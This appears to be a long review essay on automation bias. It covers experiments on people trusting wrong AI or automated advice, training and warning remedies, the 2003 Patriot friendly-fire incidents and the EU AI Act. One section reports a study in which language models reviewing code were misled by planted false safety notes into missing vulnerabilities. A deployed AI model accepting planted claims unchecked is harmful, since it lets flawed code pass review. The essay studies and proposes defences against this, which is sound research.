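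Jones and colleagues varied people's early experience with an AI. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with the AI. The AI argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions. The fifth discussion tested how much the students still relied on it. In some of the experiments, but not others, participants learned the correct answer after each discussion.

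With this feedback, people followed the always-right AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the always-right AI 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, so a good record gave no advantage. Lack of knowledge explains the effect of feedback well. The questions had two possible answers, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, which is no better than guessing. Without feedback, people in the experiment had little way of knowing which AI had been giving them bad advice.

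The large effect of feedback counts against a strong form of commitment, because people stopped following an AI once they saw that it was wrong. But the groups saw different evidence, so the experiment can't distinguish commitment from ordinary learning.

Reliance on the AI was also high from the start and fell only when people saw it make mistakes. They may have brought this trust with them, since most people have probably encountered such a system before their first discussion in an experiment. An unfamiliar kind of aid would give the experimenter more control, though the results might apply less well to AI assistants.

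### Pathologists and tumour cells

*Stuck on Suggestions* describes an attempt to measure automation bias and anchoring in the same experiment. Twenty-eight pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real system that performed well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

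Overall, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with time pressure.

To measure automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one method of DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of 25%. This made a wrong estimate right in 29 cases and a right estimate wrong in 38. The researchers report these 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%.

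That rate is hard to interpret because the 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If, for example, the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for 140 estimates (25%), and the experts had judged 112 of these correctly on their own (80%), they would have switched from correct to wrong in 38 of 112 possible cases (34%).

To measure anchoring, the researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's prediction (weight 0.44). However, the measures of anchoring and automation bias can pick up the same behaviour. Suppose the true value and an expert's first estimate are both 30%, and the AI predicts 10%. If she moves halfway to the AI's prediction, she ends at 20%, crosses the 25% threshold and counts as a case of automation bias. If the true value and her first estimate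 are both 60% and the AI predicts 20%, moving halfway takes her to 40%. She has moved twice as far, but doesn't count because she is still above the threshold.

The weights could also arise partly without any influence from the AI. Suppose the true value is 60%, the AI predicts 60%, and an expert first estimates 40%. Two weeks later, she ignores the AI but looks more carefully and estimates 50%. The model would treat this as moving halfway towards the AI, when she had only moved closer to the truth. The same problem affects a comparison of good and bad predictions. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts may have been able to tell good predictions from bad ones, but more accurate second estimates would produce the same pattern even if the experts ignored the AI.

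A third round without the AI would have shown how much the estimates changed on their own. The results from Bänfer and colleagues suggest that such changes could be common, but their pathologists judged a different feature at different cutoffs, so we can't subtract their rates from the 7%. We could also count the cases where the AI agreed with the expert's first judgement but the expert's estimate then crossed the threshold anyway, since following advice can't explain those changes.

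The number of correct-to-wrong switches was the same with and without the countdown (19 out of 280 in each condition). In these cases, the average error was larger with the countdown (27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4), and the researchers concluded that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But even if we treat the 38 estimates as independent, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five.

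There is better evidence that the experts gave the AI more weight when they were hurried. Its weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate measure of how far they moved towards its advice also rose significantly. This need not be a bias, because the experts' own estimates were worse under time pressure and it made sense for them to rely on the AI more.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which could be because they knew more or because they trusted it less. The researchers used a single measure of reliance for both automation bias and anchoring in this analysis, so it can't show which of the two decreases with experience. They also didn't include a human adviser or vary when the prediction appeared. The experiment shows that experts moved their estimates toward the AI's, sometimes for the worse, but it doesn't separate the possible reasons.

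### An operator that can start afresh

Unlike a person, a language model can judge the same case again as though for the first time, because a new request need not include anything from the previous one. Liu and Gao (2026) used this in *Trusting the Tool*, a study where language models were the operators. The models read short pieces of software, along with notes from a program that analyses code, and decided whether each piece contained a security flaw.

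Liu and Gao wrote some false notes that the models could have refuted by reading the code. In a false assurance, they claimed that flawed code contained a safety check, and in a false alarm, they claimed that repaired code lacked one. Each model judged the same code several times with different notes, including true notes about the same operations. This comparison is difficult to make with people because they may remember the code from earlier trials.

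A model called deepseek-chat found the flaw in 75% of 83 pieces of flawed code when given true notes, and in 64% when given false assurances. False alarms raised the share of repaired code that it correctly judged safe from 67% to 79%. The alarms apparently prompted the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then found. In a replication with seven other models, false assurances significantly reduced the share of flaws that four of them found, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

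The models might have accepted false assurances because they couldn't refute them, since it is harder to establish that a check is missing than to find one that exists. To test this, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the same code in a separate request and asked it to test each claim and quote the lines that decided it. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, but only 2% of the true assurances. During the original task, it had disputed a false assurance in 28% of its answers, compared with 80% for false alarms. Both figures are probably too low, because Liu and Gao's method misses roughly a quarter of such disputes. In most cases, then, the model could have refuted the assurance but didn't check it.

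Some difference in ability remained. Among 57 pairs of flawed and repaired code, the model refuted every false assurance about the flawed version in 36 pairs and every false alarm about the repaired version in 48. It also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so part of its success with false alarms came from a general tendency to reject warnings.

The wording of the task may also have encouraged deference. The instructions for finding flaws described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", but the separate request to check the claims did not. A model that accepted a note without checking it was therefore trusting a source it had been told was reliable. The description covered both assurances and alarms, so it can't easily explain why the models trusted assurances more, but it may have raised their trust in the assurances.

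Liu and Gao also printed the relevant line of code next to each note, but this didn't help, even when the line contradicted the note. Asking the model for a verdict before showing it the notes also made little difference when the assurances were false. Checking the claims in a separate step and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better. In a test on new code, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws from 54% to 66% when the assurances were false. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant.

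Even these operators gave somewhat unstable answers, although Liu and Gao used the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable. They also abandoned an analysis of how often false notes reversed a model's verdict, because changes to the prompt unrelated to its content reversed it about as often. Experiments therefore need a repeat judgement even when the operator has no memory of its first answer.

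The results don't show that people accept wrong advice for the same reasons as the models. The study also couldn't test whether early experience creates a lasting commitment to a tool, because the models kept no memory of earlier pieces of code. A researcher could test this by placing a history of earlier cases in the conversation, with the tool's successes first for one copy of the model and its failures first for another. Everything else the two copies read could be identical.

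## What do training, warnings and explanations reveal about the cause?

If training, a warning or an explanation stops people from following wrong advice, the lack of it was probably part of the cause. This isn't certain, because a remedy can relieve a problem that its absence didn't cause, as aspirin does with headaches. Most remedies also change more than one thing. Warning people that a system makes mistakes teaches them something about it, but also gives them a reason to look at the evidence, and may make them reject more advice, both good and bad.

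### Teaching students about the two kinds of error

Skitka tested several remedies in a second study with the same flight task. The 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives, and the students knew that it was fallible. Some crews were told that they could check the aid's directives, and others that they had to. A third group was told that they had to check and was also taught that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

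Crews that had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives. Those told only that they must check followed 3.31, and those told that they could check followed 3.84. The "Verify" prompt and the second crew member made no significant difference. No remedy reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

Skitka reports that the lesson about errors worked significantly better than either of the other instructions, but the published averages and standard deviations support only part of this claim. With 32 crews for each kind of training, a gap as large as that between 2.59 and 3.84 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, while one as large as that between 2.59 and 3.31 would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the lesson, because both sets of crews were told to check.

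If the lesson did help, domain knowledge is unlikely to be the reason, because the lesson taught students nothing new about reading the gauges. The other students' problem was not simply that they didn't realise they should check, because ordering them to check made little difference, even when the order was repeated on the screen with every directive. They may have known they should check but left it to the aid anyway. Perhaps the lesson gave students a reason to think checking was worth the effort.

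The lesson could also have worked by preventing premature commitment. Students heard it before they first used the aid, when, according to Langer's theory, a reason to think critically matters most. Giving the same lesson halfway through would test this. If it worked just as well then, its timing would not matter.

The omission errors are harder to explain. If both kinds of error came from poor vigilance, as Skitka thought, a lesson that improved vigilance should have reduced both. Perhaps people remember what they learned about directives when they receive one, but have no such reminder when an event goes unannounced. There was also less room for improvement, because about half of the participants made no omission errors.

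The pairs did surprisingly badly. Crews followed 54% of the wrong directives on average. If each member of a pair independently followed 54%, and either would speak up on noticing a mistake, the pair would follow only 29%, or fewer than two of the six. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, and some may hardly have looked at the gauges. Each member of a pair may also have left the checking to the other. Skitka cites earlier research in which people made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task in groups of three as they did alone.

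The best-trained crews still followed 43% of the wrong directives. This is consistent with the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means eliminate.

### Letting the aid fail during training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the life-support simulation to compare only being told that an aid can fail with also seeing it fail. They warned all 24 engineering students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students but failed to announce two of the ten faults for the others. In the test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last one.

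Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely while the aid was silent than students who had only heard that failures were possible. They opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the other group, and 18% of them overlooked the first unannounced fault, compared with 80%. On the second unannounced fault, the two groups were almost equal (18% and 22%), probably because everyone had now seen the aid miss one.

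Lack of domain knowledge is a poor explanation for that 80%. All the students had practised finding faults by hand in an earlier session, and a single miss by the aid was enough for the second group to match the first. The second group lacked a realistic expectation of the aid. Their expectation may have been a premature commitment, but if so, one failure undid it. It may equally have been ordinary learning, since the aid had flagged 19 faults in a row before its first miss.

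The training had no effect on commission errors. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, and 74% of the students, split almost equally between the groups, followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Students in that experiment later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely when the aid gave no diagnosis.

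So people seem to form separate views of an aid's alarms and its diagnoses. This is evidence against the idea that a general faith in computers explains their errors, because failures of either kind should have weakened that faith. It also means that a commitment about the system may concern only one of its functions, and an experiment that tests a different function could miss it.

Better checking is associated with fewer errors but does not guarantee them. Over the first nine faults, students who went on to catch the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had opened everything they needed to prove it wrong. Like the students in the 2012 experiments who looked at the information without taking it in, they needed something other than a reminder to check.

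### Warnings and responsibility

Giving people a reason to expect errors may help them catch wrong advice more than giving them a duty to look for errors. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each set. The dashboard overrated two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

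One group read a basic description of the dashboard. A second also read that similar systems had made errors, so it was essential to check all relevant information. A third read instead that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

The warning about errors led people to check more, as measured by their time, clicks and page visits, but the text about responsibility did not. The third group agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the assessment because they felt responsible, but their logged activity did not support this.

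Both texts included an instruction to verify, so the instruction alone can't explain why only one of them worked. As in Skitka's study, people may have known they should check, but not thought it worth the effort until they had a reason to expect mistakes. The warning could also have worked by filling a gap in their knowledge of the system, since the basic description did not mention errors.

It is less clear that the warning improved decisions. People who checked more did select more suitable applicants, but they may have been more careful or more capable to begin with. The warned group also rated its own decisions more highly, but two of the four statements in that rating were about considering all the information and accepting the assessments without checking. A group that checked more would therefore score higher even if its choices were no better. A recruiter who did not know what a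 Magister was could also open the right page and still repeat the dashboard's mistake.

Warnings can also reduce commission errors just by lowering people's threshold for overriding advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people used AI advice to solve logic problems from a law school admission test and to estimate quantities in images. The experimenters tried a permanent disclaimer, highlights where the model was uncertain, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each made people follow wrong advice less often in at least some versions of the task, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. If people give up good advice along with the bad, the fall in errors is little evidence of why they had been following the bad advice.

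### Doctors trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

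Doctors who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong advice. The first group put the right diagnosis at the top of their list in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18 for the top diagnosis.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, and all six cases were equally hard, the second group scored about 62% on the cases with wrong advice, on either measure. That would mean they usually reached the right diagnosis despite the wrong advice, though some had not consulted it.

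The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a course in critical evaluation. It can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. The control group received ChatGPT's unaltered advice, so its 90.5% measures how well doctors do with good help, not what they knew on their own. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of right advice. A doctor who could not have made the diagnosis alone would do worse in the group given wrong advice, even if she ignored that advice completely.

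This loss could be large. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial, included a group without AI. Among the 58 doctors who finished it, those with a language model averaged 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. If the doctors in the first trial would have scored that low without AI, even those given wrong advice did better than they would have alone. A knowledge gap could therefore account for much of the result, although the cases may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison isn't evidence that bad advice helped. In the related trial, the model alone also outscored the doctors using it by 11.5 percentage points, so deferring to it would usually have been sensible.

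The first trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, lists possible psychological mechanisms, including diffusion of responsibility, overconfidence in technology and cognitive offloading (leaving mental work to the machine). The two groups' scores can't show which of these was responsible, or whether the cause was lack of knowledge instead.

A follow-up by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Some of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points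 higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The remedy worked, but it changed several things at once. The benchmark figure may have corrected the doctors' trust in ChatGPT, and a red light draws attention to a doubtful case. The light also gives the doctor new information by showing that other models rated the advice poorly. Even someone who understood nothing about the case could reject the advice on that basis.

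A doctor could not use the red light to find the right diagnosis. It would therefore help to know how often doctors who saw the light went on to name the correct disease. If they usually did, they had the knowledge or could look it up, and had only needed a reason to do so. The experimenters could also show another group a message asking them to recheck three cases chosen at random. Any improvement on the cases with wrong advice would then come from attention, because the message would not indicate which advice was wrong.

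### Explanations and the cost of checking

In many experiments, people who saw an explanation of an AI's advice followed wrong advice as often as people who didn't, or more often. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so an explanation should help when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. The explanations in earlier experiments often hadn't made checking much easier. Reading an AI's argument about a passage, for example, can take about as much work as reading the passage.

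They tested this in five studies with a total of 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, while people working alone in pilot studies were right about 84% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and this path crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. When the AI instead listed the path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation.

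Everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall, so the difference between highlighted and written paths is unlikely to come from domain knowledge. Clearer evidence comes from another of the studies, in which people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward for each correct maze rose from one cent to 50 cents. A higher reward doesn't improve anyone's knowledge of how to solve a maze, so some of the errors at the lower reward must have happened because people didn't try as hard as they could. This fits the idea that people use advice to save effort, although a higher reward might also lead someone to reconsider a first impression.

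In an exploratory version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each, so the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 6%. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that people are unlikely to agree with an AI when they know it is wrong, which would make discounting rare. But the experimenters had in effect done the checking for participants, and a real system that could detect its own mistakes could correct them instead of marking them.

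Mazes are also unusually well suited to explanations, because an unbroken path proves that the exit is right. Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. For example, no chart could prove that an applicant will make a good manager.

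An explanation that offers no such proof may simply make the advice more persuasive. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. The explanations improved performance overall, but the paper cautions against concluding that they helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

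The content of an explanation can matter more than whether there is one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Someone who cannot judge an answer directly can still easily notice a contradiction.

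Other flaws are easy to spot only for people who know the subject. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of research on AI explanations in medicine, physicians tend to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople and less experienced clinicians are more likely to adopt it as their own. The same explanation can therefore help an expert check the advice but persuade a novice who has no way to check it. If an explanation increases commission errors only among novices, lack of knowledge is probably part of the cause, even if the novices read everything on the screen.

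Even physicians deferred more when the AI's advice came first, especially when it included a language model's explanation. They may have committed to the AI's answer and used the explanation as a reason to keep it. Or the explanation may have persuaded them that they had less need to examine the case themselves, without making the advice any easier to check.

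## Can the cause be established after a real incident?

An accident investigator can't repeat an accident with one thing changed, as an experimenter could with a trial, so the explanation has to come from the records and memories of a single event.

### Why accidents are harder to diagnose

After an accident, investigators can't compare the operator's decision with an unaided one, because nobody has judged the same case without the system's advice. They also see mostly failures. Suppose radar operators at 50 sites all accept their system's classifications without checking, and one shoots down a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. An investigator will find that this operator didn't check, which helps to explain why he missed the error. But it doesn't show that he was unusually biased, because the other 49 didn't check either. The investigator would learn that only by visiting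 sites where nothing had gone wrong.

The contrary evidence looks obvious in hindsight, because someone who knows that the track was an aircraft also knows which readings mattered. The operator saw those readings among many others, and may have seen similar oddities turn out to be unimportant on other nights.

Asking the operator doesn't conclusively establish the cause, because people can misremember what they saw, as some of Mosier's pilots and Manzey's students did. After a fatal accident, operators usually learn the outcome before anyone interviews them, and they may fear punishment.

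### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry. The descending Tornado's flight path matched the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that such a missile was coming straight at them. Friendly aircraft carry IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment, which automatically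 answers an electronic query, but the Tornado's gave no reply. The crew fired in self-defence. US Central Command found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, and accounts differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's version. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also took it for a missile. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

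John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led a study of both incidents, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that units had put their launchers on standby after the Tornado incident to allow a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order caused a launch. The interceptor found no missile at the expected position and homed in on the F/A-18.

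If the command centre ordered a launch because it believed the classification, it made a commission error. If Hawley is right, the director had not yet decided to fire, but didn't know or forgot which mode the batteries were in and so misjudged what the order would do. There may have been other mistakes too. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but that the published summary gave no details.

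### Trust in the system

There is good evidence that the Army taught crews to trust Patriot. The RAF board found that crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, drew on the classified inquiry reports and described a culture of "trusting the system without question". He thought Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had encouraged this culture. His team named automation bias as one of two main contributors to the shootdowns, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). Kahn and colleagues also conclude that doctrine and training had biased crews towards the system.

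This evidence does less to explain why these particular crews acted as they did. Hawley wrote that they had done what the Army trained them to do, but a soldier can follow such training while privately doubting the system. A soldier who has never heard of the system's faults may have as good a reason to trust it as Hardwig's layperson has to trust an expert.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite both incidents as examples of automation bias and write that the operators had noticed incorrect displays. But the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Tornado case doesn't mention this. The two cues it describes, the missile symbol and the lack of an IFF reply, both supported firing. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, the error counts as automation bias only if the crew had access to evidence against the classification. They may have had some, since the Army now teaches trainees to query the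 system to check its classifications. The public accounts don't include what a query would have shown that night.

The number of mistakes is also not a measure of how readily crews deferred to the system. US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine of them against real ballistic missiles, so the system's classification was right in 82% of the cases in which they fired. That figure leaves out any false alarms that crews recognised and ignored. If there were many, the system was less reliable than 82% and the crews were better at overriding it than the two fatal errors suggest. The only engagement against a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado, so a good average record may have given the Patriot crew little evidence about the reliability of the kind of warning they received.

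### Accepting the classification early

Langer's theory may describe the Army better than it describes any individual. The Army formed a high opinion of Patriot in 1991 and kept it, even though operational tests showed that the system misclassified some tracks. Hawley writes that this information never reached operator training, so the crews may have had nothing to make them reconsider. After the Tornado incident, units became cautious enough to put their launchers on standby, and at least some commanders had revised their view by the second incident.

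Premature commitment is also a possible cause. The RAF board thought that if the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Deciding early therefore probably contributed to the shootdown, but it doesn't show that the crew had stopped considering other explanations. They believed a missile was coming at them, and they had been trained to fire early.

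In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, the growing confidence looks more like commitment, but it could have been reasonable. Suppose a battery is ten times as likely to report a missile when there is one as when there isn't. Two independent reports are 100 times as likely if the missile is real. But if the same interference or software fault would produce both false reports, the second report adds almost nothing and the ratio stays close to ten. To judge whether the operators' confidence was reasonable, an investigator would need to know whether they had reason to think the reports were independent, and whether the second battery's crew had already heard the first crew's judgment.

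### Missing knowledge and information

The gaps in the Tornado case are better documented. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The RAF board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

The Patriot crew also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor. However, the Tornado most likely did not reply because of a power failure in its IFF equipment, which its own crew did not know about. If the failure affected every mode, the Patriot crew would have received no reply even with the codes.

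The crew also had gaps in their knowledge of the system. Their training covered generic threats but did not focus on the threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world. A crew that knew this might have been more sceptical of the symbol on the screen.

Filling these gaps might not have saved the aircraft. Hawley reports that similar errors were still common during a 2006 test of upgraded Patriot software. But the test crews had not met their training objectives, so the test can't show how crews with good training would have done.

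Investigators disagree on how long the crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide. The RAF board put it at about one minute and Hawley at less than ten seconds, perhaps because they measured from different moments. In a minute, the crew might have been able to ask the neighbouring battery about friendly aircraft. If they had less than ten seconds, their failure to check further is hardly evidence of bias.

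From the public record, we can conclude only that the crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a wrong classification after learning to trust the system, and that they lacked information that might have exposed the error. We can't tell whether they overlooked or discounted anything. In the F/A-18 case, it isn't even clear that anyone at the command centre meant to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body that heard briefings on the incidents for months, wrote that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

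Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the engagement after launch. The board held that there had been enough evidence to abort, a judgment Hawley attributes to hindsight bias. One way to test whether he is right would be to show the same displays to other directors who don't know how the incident ended.

### Records that would help

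The table lists six kinds of record that would help to separate the explanations, and what the public accounts of the Tornado incident contain.

| Record | What it could help to show | Tornado incident |
|---|---|---|
| What was on display, and when | Whether contrary evidence was available | A missile symbol and no IFF reply |
| What the operator opened or asked for | Whether the operator failed to check | An IFF query, but no full log |
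| How long the operator had | Whether more checking was possible | About a minute, or under ten seconds |
| What the operator had been taught | Whether there was a knowledge gap, and what first impression training gave | Trust the system; little on false alarms |
| How often the operator had overridden right and wrong advice | Whether the operator usually deferred, and how well they detected errors | No figures |
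| How peers judge the same case without the advice | Whether people with similar training could have seen the error | No such test |

A record of the display can also show that the machine was right. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis air defence system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. Without a record of the display, an investigator might have blamed the crew for trusting the system too much.

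Cases in which operators held back are also useful. In 2024, the US warship Gettysburg fired at two American jets over the Red Sea and hit one. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that an investigation described rushed training, failed equipment and a commanding officer with "low situational awareness". The crew also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it. If new information stopped them, that would suggest they lacked it during the first two launches. If they had the same information throughout, a lack of information would be a poorer explanation for those launches.

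Investigators would have to create the last record in the table themselves. They could replay the radar data to similar crews, mixed in with real attacks and harmless flights so that the crews don't expect a mistake. Suppose 12 of 20 crews fire when they see the system's classification, and four of another 20 fire when they don't. If every crew that would fire without the classification would also fire with it, the classification made the difference for about eight of the 12. If the original crew was typical, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that it made the difference for them too. But investigators still wouldn't know whether the original crew had failed to check, settled too early or sensibly deferred.

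### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act treats automation bias and competence separately. Under Article 14, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't mention premature commitment, although some cases could fall under its broad description of automation bias as over-reliance. It also doesn't apply to purely military systems such as Patriot.

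These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

If a doctor follows wrong advice because she can't interpret a scan, the hospital may have failed to assign someone competent. If she can interpret the scan but relies on the software without looking at the scan herself, the software's provider may have done too little to make her aware of the risk of doing so. But the hospital's training may also have taught her to trust the software, as the Army's training did with the Patriot missile system, in which case the hospital's and provider's duties overlap.

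*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this division of responsibility and the difficulty of enforcing the awareness requirement. A regulator can check whether a provider supplied a warning, but proving that automation bias caused a particular decision is as hard as diagnosing an accident. A warning may also satisfy a duty to raise awareness without changing what people do, since even Skitka's best-trained crews followed many wrong directives.

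Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias. Such a standard could, for example, require providers to test a system with planted errors and compare its users with people judging the same cases without it. A regulator could then ask how often the system misleads competent users, without proving what one doctor was thinking.
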